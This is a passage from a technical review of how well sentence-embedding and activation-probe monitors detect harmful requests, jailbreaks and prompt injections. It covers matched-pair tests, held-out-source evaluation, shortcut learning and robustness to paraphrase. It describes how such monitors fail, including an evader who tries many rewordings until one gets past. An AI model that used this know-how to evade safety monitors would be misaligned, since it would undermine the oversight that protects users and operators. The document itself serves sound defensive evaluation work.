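The test covered five open models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Two of them were versions that other developers had modified to refuse less. Each model had its own probe, which Schwarz trained on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. For each request, Schwarz took the activations at one layer and kept the largest value at each position across the tokens. With z for the resulting list of numbers, the score is

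s = v·z, where v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖.

Here μ₁ is the average embedding of the harmful training requests and μ₀ is the average for the harmless ones, so the score measures how far a request lies in the direction from harmless to harmful.

Schwarz set each probe's threshold at the fifth percentile of its scores on another 100 harmful AdvBench requests, so that it would flag about 95% of similar requests. The probes and thresholds stayed fixed for the rest of the test. The broad test in the table used 320 more AdvBench requests and the 250 harmless prompts from XSTest.

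| Model | AUC, broad test | AUC, Twin-70 | Pairs in the right order | Harmful requests flagged | Legitimate requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
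| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

The probes scored the harmful request above the legitimate one in most pairs, but they still flagged most of the legitimate requests. On the other three sets, the probes used the same thresholds and caught 84% to 100% of harmful requests, but also flagged 47% to 100% of legitimate ones.

No probe flagged more than three of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts. Those prompts only sound dangerous, like the question about killing a Python process. Legitimate Twin-70 requests are actually about dangerous topics, so a low false positive rate on XSTest doesn't show that a monitor can handle them.

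Choosing a better threshold didn't solve the problem. Schwarz picked new thresholds using some of the Twin-70 pairs and tested them on the rest. The average of the miss rate and the false positive rate was still between 23% and 33%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Other classifiers trained on the same 200 requests had the opposite problem of missing harmful requests. Logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network flagged at most 21% of the legitimate Twin-70 requests at their own thresholds but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

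Schwarz uses the term "Entanglement Wall" for a probe that ranks broad data well, loses much of that ability on matched pairs, and keeps making errors after the threshold is reset. Three of the five probes met all these criteria, which Schwarz had fixed in advance. The results for the two Qwen models were mixed.

The models' activations contained the distinction. When Schwarz trained classifiers on three of the models' activations for Twin-70 pairs, AUC was 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs and 0.930 to 0.982 on the sets of 120 and 217 pairs. The original probes probably failed largely because they could classify their training data without learning the distinction.

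More varied training data may help even without matched pairs. Schwarz also fitted probes to 3,008 requests from 43 harmful and harmless categories. With thresholds fixed beforehand, the probes caught 87% to 97% of harmful Twin-70 requests and flagged 13% to 26% of legitimate ones. On the other sets, they flagged at most 14% of legitimate requests but caught as few as 56% of harmful ones. Schwarz also changed how the probes read the activations, so the training data may not account for all of the improvement.

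The pairs are synthetic, and no second person labelled them. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as an independent judge, agreed with 94% of Schwarz's labels but found the two requests similar in form in only 72% of pairs. Differences in form would probably make the requests easier to tell apart, so they are unlikely to explain the probes' failure.

### The same test on sentence embeddings

There is little evidence of how sentence embeddings perform on matched pairs. The most direct comes from a control in which Schwarz trained linear classifiers on the texts of some Twin-70 pairs and tested them on others, using word counts, counts of short character sequences and embeddings from MiniLM, a small sentence encoder.

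| Input to the classifier | AUC | Average of miss rate and false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.955 | 12.1% |
| Character sequences | 0.954 | 15.7% |
| MiniLM embeddings | 0.908 | 20.0% |

MiniLM did far better than guessing, so its embeddings carry some information about the requested action. But word counts did even better, so the pairs must contain telltale words, like "embezzle" in the earlier example. MiniLM's score doesn't show that its embeddings capture anything beyond those words.

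These classifiers had seen matched pairs in training. In the harder version of the test, classifiers are trained on broad data and then applied to the pairs. Classifiers using word counts and character sequences scored 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad data but only 0.535 and 0.567 on Twin-70, which is close to guessing. So vocabulary alone is almost enough to pass the broad test. Schwarz didn't run this version with MiniLM, and no published study seems to have run it on a current sentence encoder.

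Kim, Jung and colleagues studied what sentence encoders capture about safety in *Safe-Embed*, a 2024 workshop paper cited in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*. The encoders available then were much weaker than today's best, so the test needs repeating.

Test sets for over-refusal, in which a chatbot turns down harmless requests that sound dangerous, could fill part of the gap. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) used three frozen encoders to build a detector that learns only from safe text. It flags a prompt if its embedding does not lie among those of about 40,000 ordinary prompts. They report 75% fewer over-refusals than traditional methods on OR-Bench, one such test set. This is encouraging, but a relative reduction can still leave many false alarms. If the older method flagged 80% of the harmless prompts, the new one would flag 20%.

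Most of the detector's other results don't test whether it recognises intent. For each benchmark, Ganguly and colleagues took the harmful texts from that benchmark and the safe ones from their own collection of ordinary chatbot prompts. The 2.0% false positive rate on OffensEval, a set of offensive social media posts, is therefore the rate of false alarms on those prompts, not on harmless posts. The detector could have distinguished the offensive posts from the prompts by recognising that they were social media posts.

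The approach is also weak in principle, because a legitimate question about malicious software may be as unusual among ordinary prompts as a harmful one. Distance from typical text therefore can't be expected to separate the two. The operator could add legitimate questions on dangerous topics to the safe collection, but harmful requests would then resemble some of the safe examples.

Studies of language models' internal states suggest that harmless requests on dangerous topics lie close to harmful ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) measured the cosine similarity of internal states and found that prompts that trigger over-refusal are closer to malicious prompts than normal prompts are. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) found that its jailbreak signal separated harmful from safe prompts less well when the safe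 prompts were on sensitive subjects. The same is probably true of sentence embeddings, since training rewards encoders for placing texts on similar topics close together.

Activation probes detect some things beyond vocabulary. On XSTest, Tsatsos got AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931 from activation probes and 0.728 from the best classifier that used only surface features, such as words. On OR-Bench the probes' lead was smaller, with AUCs of 0.669 to 0.840 against 0.640. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) notes that XSTest has only 450 prompts, 250 safe and 200 unsafe. Comparing a sentence encoder with word counts in a similar way would take little compute.

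An operator can also write matched pairs for the topics that matter locally. A school might pair a request for help blackmailing a classmate with a request for help from a student who is being blackmailed. The operator then trains the head on its usual data, fixes the threshold and counts how many requests of each kind the head flags. If some pairs are used for training, both halves of each pair need to stay on the same side of the train-test split. Seventy pairs are enough to expose a serious fault but not to measure recall precisely. A head that catches 66 of 70 harmful requests could have a true recall from 86% to 98%.

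*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* also uses a "severity ladder", a series of five similar requests that become gradually more harmful. One ladder starts with a monthly budget, includes hiding income from the tax authority, and ends with money laundering. If a monitor scores the budget about the same as the laundering, it's mostly responding to the subject of money.

### Jailbreak and injection detectors

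Much of the research on embeddings and intent concerns attacks on the AI system itself, such as jailbreaks. Prompt injection is another such attack, in which an attacker tries to make the system follow the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's, sometimes through an email or web page that the system reads.

In *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, Ayub and Majumdar (2024) collected 467,057 prompts, 24% of them malicious, and trained classifiers on embeddings from three frozen encoders. The table gives the classifiers' AUCs.

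| Encoder | Numbers per text | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 1,536 | 0.637 | 0.726 | 0.764 |
| GTE-large | 1,024 | 0.612 | 0.690 | 0.731 |
| MiniLM | 384 | 0.608 | 0.687 | 0.730 |

These low scores probably understate how well the heads rank prompts. The paper's figures are consistent if its AUCs were computed from yes/no decisions and its "recall" of 0.870 for the best head is actually overall accuracy. An AUC computed this way is the average of recall and the share of benign prompts cleared. Under these assumptions, the random forest on OpenAI embeddings caught about 56% of malicious prompts and flagged about 4% of benign ones. Logistic regression caught about 32% at a similar false positive rate. A lower threshold would have caught more, and an AUC based on graded scores would probably be higher.

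Ayub and Majumdar found no clear linear separation between malicious and benign prompts in two-dimensional plots. The two main directions in the data accounted for only about a quarter of the variation, so the plots could easily have missed a useful direction in the 1,536-dimensional embeddings. Logistic regression's weak performance is better evidence against linear separation. But the random forest's lead may come partly from memorisation, because about 97% of the prompts, before deduplication, came from a single collection, and a random split can put near-copies of a prompt in both the training and test sets.

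Their comparison with four fine-tuned detectors is also hard to use. One detector has an AUC of 0.500, no better than guessing, but a precision of 0.762. Guessing which prompts were malicious would give a precision of about 0.24, so the published figure seems to be the precision for benign prompts.

Jayathilaka (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning*, used MiniLM, one of the encoders Ayub and Majumdar tested, with the same kind of classification head, and classified all 102 test prompts correctly. Logistic regression on MiniLM caught only about a quarter of the malicious prompts in Ayub and Majumdar's data, by the calculation above. The paper attributes its perfect score to the small, controlled dataset, which had 509 prompts. The two results show that a detector's score is hard to interpret without knowing what kinds of prompts it had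 to tell apart.

*Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared each injected text with a clean version of the same text. A fine-tuned Sentence-BERT encoder caught 82% of injections. This result doesn't apply to independent monitors, which normally have no clean version to compare a message with.

### The prototype study

The strongest recent results come from Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*. They gave all-mpnet-base-v2, a general sentence encoder, further contrastive training for each dataset, using about 16,000 pairs of texts with the same or different safety labels.

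They then compared two ways of using the embeddings. The first was a linear classifier. The second clustered the harmful and harmless training texts separately and took the centre of each cluster as a prototype. A new text's score then depends on whether it is closer to a harmful or a harmless prototype. The table gives the results for texts from the same dataset as the training data.

| Dataset | Unit of text | AUC, classifier | AUC, prototypes | Classifier's recall | Classifier's false positive rate |
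|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Prompt | 0.987 | 0.986 | 93.9% | 5.0% |
| WildJailbreak | Prompt | 0.991 | 0.990 | 95.5% | 4.4% |
| BeaverTails | Question and answer | 0.894 | 0.877 | 81.4% | 16.8% |

If 2% of texts were harmful, the classifier's precision would be about 28% at the WildGuardMix rates and 9% at the BeaverTails rates.

BeaverTails is harder partly because each label depends on the answer as well as the question. The same question can appear with a safe answer and an unsafe one, so the question's topic alone doesn't determine the label. This makes BeaverTails a little like a matched-pair test, though the answers aren't matched in wording.

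The further training raised the classifier's accuracy by 3.8 to 12.6 percentage points across four datasets. The classifier was 94.4% accurate on WildGuardMix, so with the encoder as released it would have been between 82% and 91% accurate. An operator with a frozen encoder can expect accuracy in that range at best.

If the adapted embeddings captured harmful intent in general, a classifier trained on one dataset should also work on the others. Qiu and Li tested all 12 pairings of a training dataset with a different test dataset, and the mean AUC was 0.764. When the classifier was trained on WildJailbreak and tested on BeaverTails, its AUC was 0.595. Differences in labelling and in the unit of text explain some of this weak transfer, but the classifier had also clearly learned a lot that was specific to its training dataset.

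The fourth dataset, TomGibbs, contains multi-message conversations. Of its harmless test conversations, 168 are completely benign and 160 contain harmful or toxic words but have a benign goal, which makes the second group close to an over-refusal test. Qiu and Li scored the conversation so far after each message and counted it as flagged if any score passed the threshold. The prototype method flagged none of the completely benign conversations and 45% of those with harmful words. When it scored each message separately, the rates were 29% and 75%. The ordinary classifier flagged every conversation, harmful or not, because its threshold had been set for complete prompts and didn't suit partial ones. Even with an encoder trained on safety labels, a monitor can therefore flag harmless conversations because they contain alarming words.

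### Whether an attack's style counts as intent

Jailbreak prompts often have a recognisable style, and a detector may learn that style instead of what the user is requesting. Galinkin and Sablotny, for example, trained their detector on prompts labelled as jailbreaks rather than by the action requested.

The style of a jailbreak prompt is arguably evidence that the writer wants something the chatbot would refuse, because few people write an elaborate prompt to get around a chatbot's rules by accident. The argument is stronger for prompt injection, because the attempt to take control is itself the harmful action. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) similarly argues that attacks that try to extract sensitive information are in some ways easier to identify than unsafe answers, because the attacks have a concrete goal, while people often disagree about which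 answers are unsafe.

The case against is that a request's style does not always show whether it is harmful. A student may use a jailbreak to get a rude poem, while someone who plainly asks for help with blackmail uses no special style. People also write about attacks for good reasons, such as for a computer science class. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a review of prompt injection detection, says that trained classifiers raise substantial false alarms on legitimate questions about the attacks.

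WildJailbreak allows a partial test, because some of its harmless prompts resemble attacks. Qiu and Li tested their detector only on prompts in this adversarial style, both harmful and harmless. A detector that responded only to the style would have done little better than guessing, but theirs had an AUC of 0.991. Adapted embeddings must therefore carry information about the request itself, even when it is written like an attack. However, the harmful and harmless requests weren't matched by topic, so the classifier may have recognised dangerous subjects rather than harmful actions.

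It makes sense for an independent monitor to label attempted jailbreaks and harmful requests separately. A school can use the "attempted jailbreak" label to see that a student is testing the chatbot's limits, which may call for a conversation with a teacher. The "harmful request" label should depend on the requested action, regardless of how the request is written, so its training data should include harmless requests written like jailbreaks and harmful ones written plainly.

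## Testing the monitor on sources it has not seen

Researchers usually test a head on a random split. They pool all their labelled texts, train the head on most of them and test it on the rest, so every source in the test set also appears in the training set. If the harmful and harmless texts come from different sources, as they did for Reflex-Guard, the head can score well just by recognising the source.

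Suppose an operator takes harmful texts from a collection of jailbreaks and harmless ones from a set of homework questions. Writing style predicts the label perfectly, so training gives it a large weight. The head adds 3 points if a text is written like the jailbreak collection and 1 point if it asks for something harmful, and it flags any score of 2 or more. On a random split, harmful texts score 4 and harmless ones score 0, so the head makes no mistakes. At a school, the head misses a student's plain request for help with blackmail, which scores 1, and flags an elaborate role-playing prompt meant to get a rude poem, which scores 3.

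Embeddings allow this shortcut because they reflect a text's source as well as its meaning. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) clustered embeddings of tweets and bills from US politics and found that the source strongly affected which texts were grouped together.

A head can also rely on the subjects in a dataset. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* used only the question to predict whether a chatbot's answer was safe. With four frozen models, AUC was 0.68 to 0.73 on BeaverTails and 0.74 to 0.83 on PKU-SafeRLHF, another set of labelled answers, even though no question appeared in both training and test data. When the paper kept only questions that had both a safe and an unsafe answer, AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.55 on BeaverTails and to exactly 0.50 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Much of a head's score on the unfiltered datasets could therefore come from the subject of the question.

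### The held-out-source procedure

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, uses a version of the held-out-source test called leave-one-dataset-out, in which each dataset takes a turn as the test set. An operator can run it as follows:

1. Record the source of every text, and merge sources that share an origin. Fomin merged two sets of attempts to extract a password because both used the same system prompt.
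2. Remove texts that appear in more than one source. In Fomin's collection, 10.5% of texts were exact copies across datasets, all of them harmless.
3. Set one source aside and train a head on the others. Use only those others to choose the normalisation, the penalty on large weights and the threshold.
4. Score the source that was set aside, without adjusting anything afterwards.
5. Return it to the pool, set aside the next source and train a new head. Continue until every source has had its turn.
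6. Report the result for each source next to the random-split score.

The encoder is frozen, so the operator has to embed each text only once. Fomin reports that training a logistic regression took minutes per held-out dataset.

Recall is measured on harmful texts and the false positive rate on harmless ones, so a source that contains only one kind can give only one of these measures and no AUC. Fomin computes a single AUC by pooling the scores from every round, which means comparing scores from different heads. If one head's scores are all slightly too high, the pooled AUC can drop even though that head ranks its own test set well.

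### Jailbreak detectors on frozen embeddings

Galinkin and Sablotny provide the clearest case with frozen embeddings. They combined three collections of prompts. The largest, DAN, had 16,545 prompts, including 1,405 jailbreaks that people had shared online. The second, jackhhao, had 666 jailbreaks and 640 other prompts, and the third had 126 jailbreaks generated by a testing tool. Removing duplicates left 17,085 prompts, 1,580 of them jailbreaks. They used 80% of these prompts for training.

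The best detector was a random forest trained on embeddings from a Snowflake encoder. A second random forest used NVE5, an encoder from Nvidia. The table compares both with PromptGuard, a publicly available detector whose developers fine-tuned a whole language model for the task.

| Test set | Detector | F1 | Jailbreaks missed | Other prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | Snowflake | 0.833 | 21.9% | 0.9% |
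| Their own | NVE5 | 0.824 | 23.8% | 0.9% |
| Their own | PromptGuard | 0.452 | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| ToxicChat | Snowflake | 0.283 | 81.3% | 0.2% |
| ToxicChat | NVE5 | 0.333 | 29.7% | 4.6% |
| ToxicChat | PromptGuard | 0.529 | 18.7% | 2.0% |
| JailbreakHub | Snowflake | 0.960 | 4.4% | 0.4% |
| JailbreakHub | NVE5 | 0.619 | 0.3% | 14.3% |
| JailbreakHub | PromptGuard | 0.303 | 4.5% | 50.7% |

The two random forests performed almost identically on their own test set, so an operator with only that result would have had no reason to prefer NVE5, which caught far more of ToxicChat's jailbreaks. Cross-validation was even more misleading, giving the Snowflake detector an average F1 of 0.974.

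PromptGuard did far worse than the two random forests on the forests' own test set, but better than both on ToxicChat. A detector has an advantage when it is compared with others on data from its own training sources.

The ToxicChat error rates are consistent with a test set of 91 jailbreaks, of which the Snowflake detector caught 17. The 95% interval for its recall is 12% to 28%, so chance can't explain the drop from 78%. A misplaced threshold might explain some of it. The detector flagged only 0.2% of the other prompts, so a lower threshold would probably have caught more jailbreaks with a tolerable number of false alarms. Galinkin and Sablotny don't report AUC on ToxicChat, which would have shown how well the detector ranked jailbreaks above other prompts, regardless of threshold.

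The paper describes JailbreakHub as the most realistic of the three tests, but it shares an origin with the DAN prompts and may contain texts from the training data. The published error rates fit a test set with exactly 666 jailbreaks, the number in the jackhhao collection. If those are the same prompts, about 80% of them were in the training set. A detector that caught all of these because it was trained on them, and 78% of the rest, would have a recall of 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 78%, or about 96%, the same as the Snowflake detector's.

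This match suggests overlap but doesn't prove it. The NVE5 detector flagged 14% of JailbreakHub's harmless prompts, which would be odd if it had trained on most of them. Anyone citing the F1 of 0.960 as evidence of generalisation should first compare the two sets of texts.

### Holding out each dataset in turn

ToxicChat is only one new source, and it might be an unusually hard one. Fomin tested many more, though with activation probes instead of sentence embeddings. The 18 datasets contain about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. They include jailbreaks, prompt injections, harmful requests, ordinary instructions and business emails. Merging the two password sets left 17 datasets, of which six were entirely malicious, five were entirely harmless and six had both kinds of text.

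Logistic regression on activations from Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on held-out datasets. Fomin repeated the comparison on three other models and reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points. The largest gap may be 16.9 points, the difference between the two AUCs given for that model (0.998 and 0.829).

For six datasets, Fomin could also compare the monitor's accuracy on new texts from a dataset it had already seen with its accuracy when it had seen none of that dataset. The two columns use different samples of each dataset.

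| Dataset | Malicious share | Accuracy, familiar dataset | Accuracy, held-out dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The probe's false positive rate on Enron, a collection of ordinary business emails, rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when the probe hadn't trained on any of them. A school could see a similar rise if its harmless training texts didn't resemble what students write.

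The shortcut is easiest to learn from datasets with only one label, but those datasets don't account for the whole gap. The gap still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both labels.

Holding out one dataset can still be too easy a test if a similar one stays in training. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests. The probe's accuracy on these two datasets was 71.1% when Fomin held them out one at a time, but fell to 44.6% when Fomin held out both together.

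Fomin tried seven standard fixes, such as giving small datasets more weight, balancing the classes and training the classifier to ignore the dataset. They changed average accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, so none came close to closing the gap.

The worst result came from removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the targeted ones must have carried information about attacks too. Removing the targeted directions raised accuracy by 21 points on one set of email attacks and lowered it by 34 points on a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools.

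*The Medium Is Not the Message* reports more success with a similar technique, which removed information about the source from text embeddings without degrading other aspects of performance. But its aim was to compare documents by meaning, and information about the source only interferes with that. In a harm dataset where every text from one source is harmful, the source also indicates the label, so removing information about the source is likely to remove some information about harm. Neither work tried the technique on a harm head trained on sentence embeddings.

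### What carries over to sentence embeddings

A head trained on text embeddings could use the same shortcut, because a sentence encoder also gives it some information about where a text came from. Fomin found an average similarity of 0.635 between embeddings of texts from the same dataset and 0.545 between embeddings of texts from different ones. For activations, the averages were 0.751 and 0.662, so the difference was about 0.09 in both cases.

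Fomin's results don't show how large the drop would be on a student's messages. The drop varied by a factor of two even among the four language models, and many of the datasets contain attacks on AI agents, which have little in common with those messages.

*A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* tests this more directly, using the frozen mpnet encoder. Like Schwarz's probes, its simple head scores each text along the difference between the two classes' average embeddings. The table gives AUC for every combination of training and test data. A jury of language models labeled the third dataset, Aegis.

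| Training data | Tested on BeaverTails | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.682 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.613 | 0.690 | 0.662 |
| Aegis | 0.560 | 0.579 | 0.793 |

The average score is 0.69 when the training and test data come from the same dataset and 0.63 when they don't. BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF transfer well to each other, and the head trained on PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better on BeaverTails than the one trained on BeaverTails. Overlapping teams built these two datasets, though, so transfer between them is only a mild test of how a monitor handles a new source. The losses are larger when one of the datasets is Aegis. Part of the 0.793 for training and testing on Aegis probably comes from differences in the subjects of the questions, because the paper couldn't match safe and unsafe answers to the same question in that dataset.

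All these scores are low, partly because matching the questions removed an easy clue and partly because the head is so simple. Qiu and Li achieved a mean AUC of 0.764 across datasets with a stronger method, but they had trained the encoder further on safety labels.

### Local and public training data

If a head depends on the sources in its training data, it should work best when trained on texts that resemble what the monitor will read. Tan and colleagues tested this for LionGuard 2. Training on Singaporean comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3 out of 100, while training on public English datasets alone gave 45.3. Adding the public datasets to the Singaporean comments raised the average only to 81.5.

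The comparison probably exaggerates how much local data helps in general. Most of the paper's benchmarks are Singaporean, and several are in Chinese, Malay or Tamil. The final training set has more than five times as many local comments as public English texts, and the paper doesn't report whether the two separate runs used equal amounts of data. The result still suggests that a few thousand real student messages would be more useful to a school than another public dataset.

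Adding public data can make a monitor worse. Tan and colleagues dropped three public datasets, including Aegis, after finding that some additions lowered F1 by as much as 30%. A language model had relabelled all of these texts, so inconsistent labels probably don't fully explain the drop.

A monitor trained on local data may miss harmful texts from other sources. LionGuard 1, which Foo and Khoo trained on forum comments, had an F1 of only 35.0 on BeaverTails. A head trained on forum insults had little chance to learn what a dangerous chatbot answer looks like. About 57% of the answers in one release of BeaverTails are unsafe, so flags placed at random would be correct about 57% of the time. If LionGuard 1's flags were at least that precise, it caught only 21% to 25% of the unsafe texts.

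LionGuard 2 has an F1 of 73.7 on BeaverTails. Its training data includes public chatbot prompts and forum comments rewritten as such prompts, but it also has a different encoder and different categories, so the improvement can't be attributed to the data alone. If 57% of the texts are unsafe, a monitor that flags everything would have an F1 of about 72, which is only slightly lower. An operator would need LionGuard 2's false positive rate on BeaverTails to judge the improvement.

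Some of these benchmarks also influenced the training data. Tan and colleagues chose the mix of 85% local and 15% English text because it gave the highest F1 across benchmarks. Even if the benchmark texts never appeared in training, the scores are probably somewhat higher than they would be on a source that wasn't used to make such choices.

### A shortcut that a frozen model avoided

Frozen features may offer some protection against shortcuts. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) trained three detectors to find malicious instructions hidden in documents. They fine-tuned every weight of two encoders, PIGuard and Prompt Guard 2. For the third, PIShield, they trained only a linear probe with 4,097 parameters on activations from a frozen Llama model.

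| Detector | Parameters trained | F1, all sources | Harmless Wikipedia texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 184 million | 0.948 | 39.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 279 million | 0.941 | 47.2% |
| PIShield | 4,097 | 0.991 | 0.3% |

Both fine-tuned encoders had learned a shortcut, treating Wikipedia text as suspicious, which their overall F1 scores did not reflect. After one pass through the training data, Prompt Guard 2 flagged no harmless Wikipedia texts and had an F1 of 0.934. After three passes, it flagged 47% of them, but its F1 had risen to 0.941. An operator who chose the version with the highest F1 would therefore have picked one that used the shortcut.

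The paper suggests that fine-tuning a whole encoder makes it easier to learn such shortcuts. This is plausible, since a linear probe has far fewer ways to fit the data. But PIShield also uses a much larger model than the other two detectors, so its advantage may come from better features. Fine-tuning that same model would separate the two explanations.

The result is also limited evidence for embedding monitors. PIShield uses activations rather than text embeddings, and Wikipedia was one of the training sources, so this wasn't a held-out-source test. A monitor that uses frozen features can still learn the wrong signal. Before Szczepaniak and colleagues retrained it, the released version of PIShield flagged 97.6% of harmless texts from Alpaca and none from Wikipedia. It seems to have learned to flag anything that looked like an instruction.

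### A test protocol

An operator should hold out at least one source of harmful texts for each kind of harm the monitor covers, along with any closely related sources. For self-harm, the operator might train on Reddit posts and test on messages to a chatbot. If possible, the held-out source should also contain harmless texts, so that the head can't score well just by recognising the source.

The test also needs harmless sources that the monitor has not seen, including some that sound harmful. Tsatsos's activation probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions but raised many false alarms on harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A school could hold out a set of harmless essays and questions about war, drugs and suicide.

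The most important source is the monitor's own traffic. The operator should reserve some local messages for the final test, keep each student's messages on one side of the split, and test on messages sent later than any in the training data. A source no longer counts as held out once anyone has used it to choose an encoder, a dataset or a threshold.

For each source, the report should give the number of harmful and harmless texts, the recall, and the false positive rate at a threshold fixed beforehand. It should add AUC where the source has both kinds of text, because a good AUC with poor recall suggests that the threshold is the problem. Results on the worst source deserve as much attention as the average. Fomin also recommends training a classifier to predict which dataset a text came from. If it succeeds easily, readers should treat the random-split score with extra caution. The monitor's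 own confidence can't replace these checks, since word-count classifiers, for example, can assign high confidence to wrong predictions on a new source.

Setting the threshold for a new source mainly requires labeled harmless messages from that source. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) used 100 harmless prompts to set an activation probe's threshold for a 5% false positive rate, and got rates between 4% and 9% on new prompts. A monitor for rare harms needs a lower rate, and therefore more labels. With 100 harmless messages and a target of 2%, sampling error alone could put the true rate between 0.2% and about 5%. With 1,000 messages, the range narrows to between 1.2% and 3.0%.

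Recall is measured on harmful messages, which are harder to find. If a monitor catches 80 of 100 harmful messages, its true recall is probably between 71% and 87%. If 2% of messages are harmful, a random sample would need about 5,000 messages to contain 100 harmful ones. The operator can find more by searching counsellors' records or students' reports. Searching with the monitor would inflate the recall estimate, because it would mainly find messages the monitor already catches.

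A random sample of unflagged messages gives a separate check on how many harmful messages the monitor misses. If reviewers read 1,000 and find nothing harmful, probably fewer than 0.3% of all unflagged messages are harmful. If 2% of all messages are harmful, recall would then be at least about 85%.

An operator can use local labels to improve the head as well as test it, if the messages used for each are different. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* found that 80 to 634 labelled unsafe answers, depending on the dataset, were enough to recover most of the simple head's ranking ability.

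Unlabelled messages are a poor replacement when harm is rare. Suppose a share π of local messages is harmful, and let μ₁, μ₀ and μ be the average embeddings of harmful, harmless and all messages. Then

μ − μ₀ = π(μ₁ − μ₀).

The difference on the left points from harmless towards harmful, and calculating it requires labels only for some harmless messages. But at a base rate of 2%, it is only a fiftieth as long as the difference between harmful and harmless messages, so small differences between the two samples can obscure it. In the paper's test of this approach with 5% unsafe answers, AUC fell to between 0.46 and 0.56. A school with a base rate of 2% would therefore need people to find and label its harmful examples.

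## Paraphrase, misspelling and hostile rewriting

A monitor that works well on its own users' messages can still fail when the wording changes. For example, a school's monitor might flag "I'm going to beat him up after school" but miss the same threat written differently.

| Change | Example | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Honest paraphrase | "He's getting a beating once lessons finish." | People word the same thought differently |
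| Accidental noise | "im gona beat him up aftr school" | Haste or weak spelling |
| Translation or mixed languages | "Le voy a pegar after school." | The writer speaks more than one language |
| Deliberate rewriting | Any wording the intended reader still understands | The writer wants to avoid the alarm |

Contrastive training should help with paraphrases that aren't meant to evade the monitor, because many of its training pairs express related meanings in different words. So a head that flags one wording of a threat has a good chance of flagging another. Training helps with misspellings and other languages only if the training text contained enough of them.

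Training doesn't guarantee robustness to deliberate rewriting. It lowers the average loss over texts that people wrote for ordinary reasons, which doesn't limit the error on any single text. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of the ways to word a threat. Someone who isn't trying to evade the monitor gets past it 1% of the time. If the misses are independent, someone who tries 100 wordings has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one that works. That person needs to know which attempts raised an alert, so an operator shouldn't show users the monitor's scores.

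### How much accuracy paraphrase costs

In *PTEB*, Frank and Afli (2025) had a language model reword the texts in standard embedding benchmarks and measured how far the scores fell. The table shows accuracy, averaged over six rounds of rewording, on one task: sorting bank customers' questions by what the customer wanted.

| Encoder | Original (%) | Reworded (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
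| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 92.2 | 85.9 | −6.3 |
| EmbeddingGemma (300 million parameters) | 85.8 | 81.2 | −4.7 |
| mxbai-embed-large | 93.7 | 87.9 | −5.8 |
| E5-Mistral | 91.0 | 84.9 | −6.1 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 92.9 | 86.8 | −6.1 |

With Qwen3, the six-point loss nearly doubled the share of wrong answers, from 7% to 13%. Scores fell more on classification than on any other type of task. Frank and Afli suspect that classification depends heavily on keywords, which rewording removes. If so, a harm head that relies on swear words or on the word "suicide" would have the same weakness.

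Rewording may lower scores more for short texts than for long ones, and many messages to a chatbot are short. On a similarity task with texts averaging 461 words, rewording did not lower scores on average, but it lowered them by two to five points on most of the tasks with sentences of about ten words.

Some of the loss may come from bad paraphrases. Language models rated the English rewordings at 4.2 to 4.7 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, but people checked only the rewordings in eight other languages, and they gave 13% of the Hausa pairs a score of zero. The banking task also has many similar categories, so a small shift in the embedding can change the answer more easily than in a yes/no decision about harm. The six-point loss is therefore a reason to test a harm monitor on paraphrases, but it is not an estimate of how much the monitor would lose.

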